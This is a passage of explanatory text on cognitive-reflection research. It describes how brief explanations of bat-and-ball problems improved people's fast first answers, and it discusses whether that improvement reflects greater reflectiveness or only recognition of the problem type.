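Boissin and colleagues (2021) taught a much narrower skill. They gave people bat-and-ball problems with different objects and prices, then briefly explained why the usual answer is wrong and how to find the right one. They used the two-response method to record both hurried and considered answers.

After the explanation, many people who had been getting the problems wrong began to give the correct answer at the first, hurried stage. If the explanation had only taught them to check, they would still have thought of the lure first and corrected it afterwards. This supports the idea that practised people can halve the obvious answer almost automatically, and shows how quickly people can learn to do so. Raoelison had found that telling people they were wrong did not significantly improve their accuracy, so the explanation of the method appears to have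 made the difference.

Much of the improvement remained when the researchers retested people about two months later. But the new problems could all be solved with the same equation as the old ones, so success on them doesn't show that people had become more reflective. Someone who has learned to halve the obvious answer has no particular reason to do better on the lily-pad problem, and even less reason to do better on the Jack and Anne problem.

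Later work has extended the method to other biases by teaching each one separately. In *Adieu Bias*, researchers gave 147 French speakers short explanations of the bat-and-ball problem, base-rate problems and conjunction problems like the one about Linda. Immediately afterwards, most participants gave correct first answers to new problems of all three kinds. These problems require only simple arithmetic or a basic rule of probability, so many participants could presumably do the mathematics before the lesson. They learned to recognise each kind of problem.
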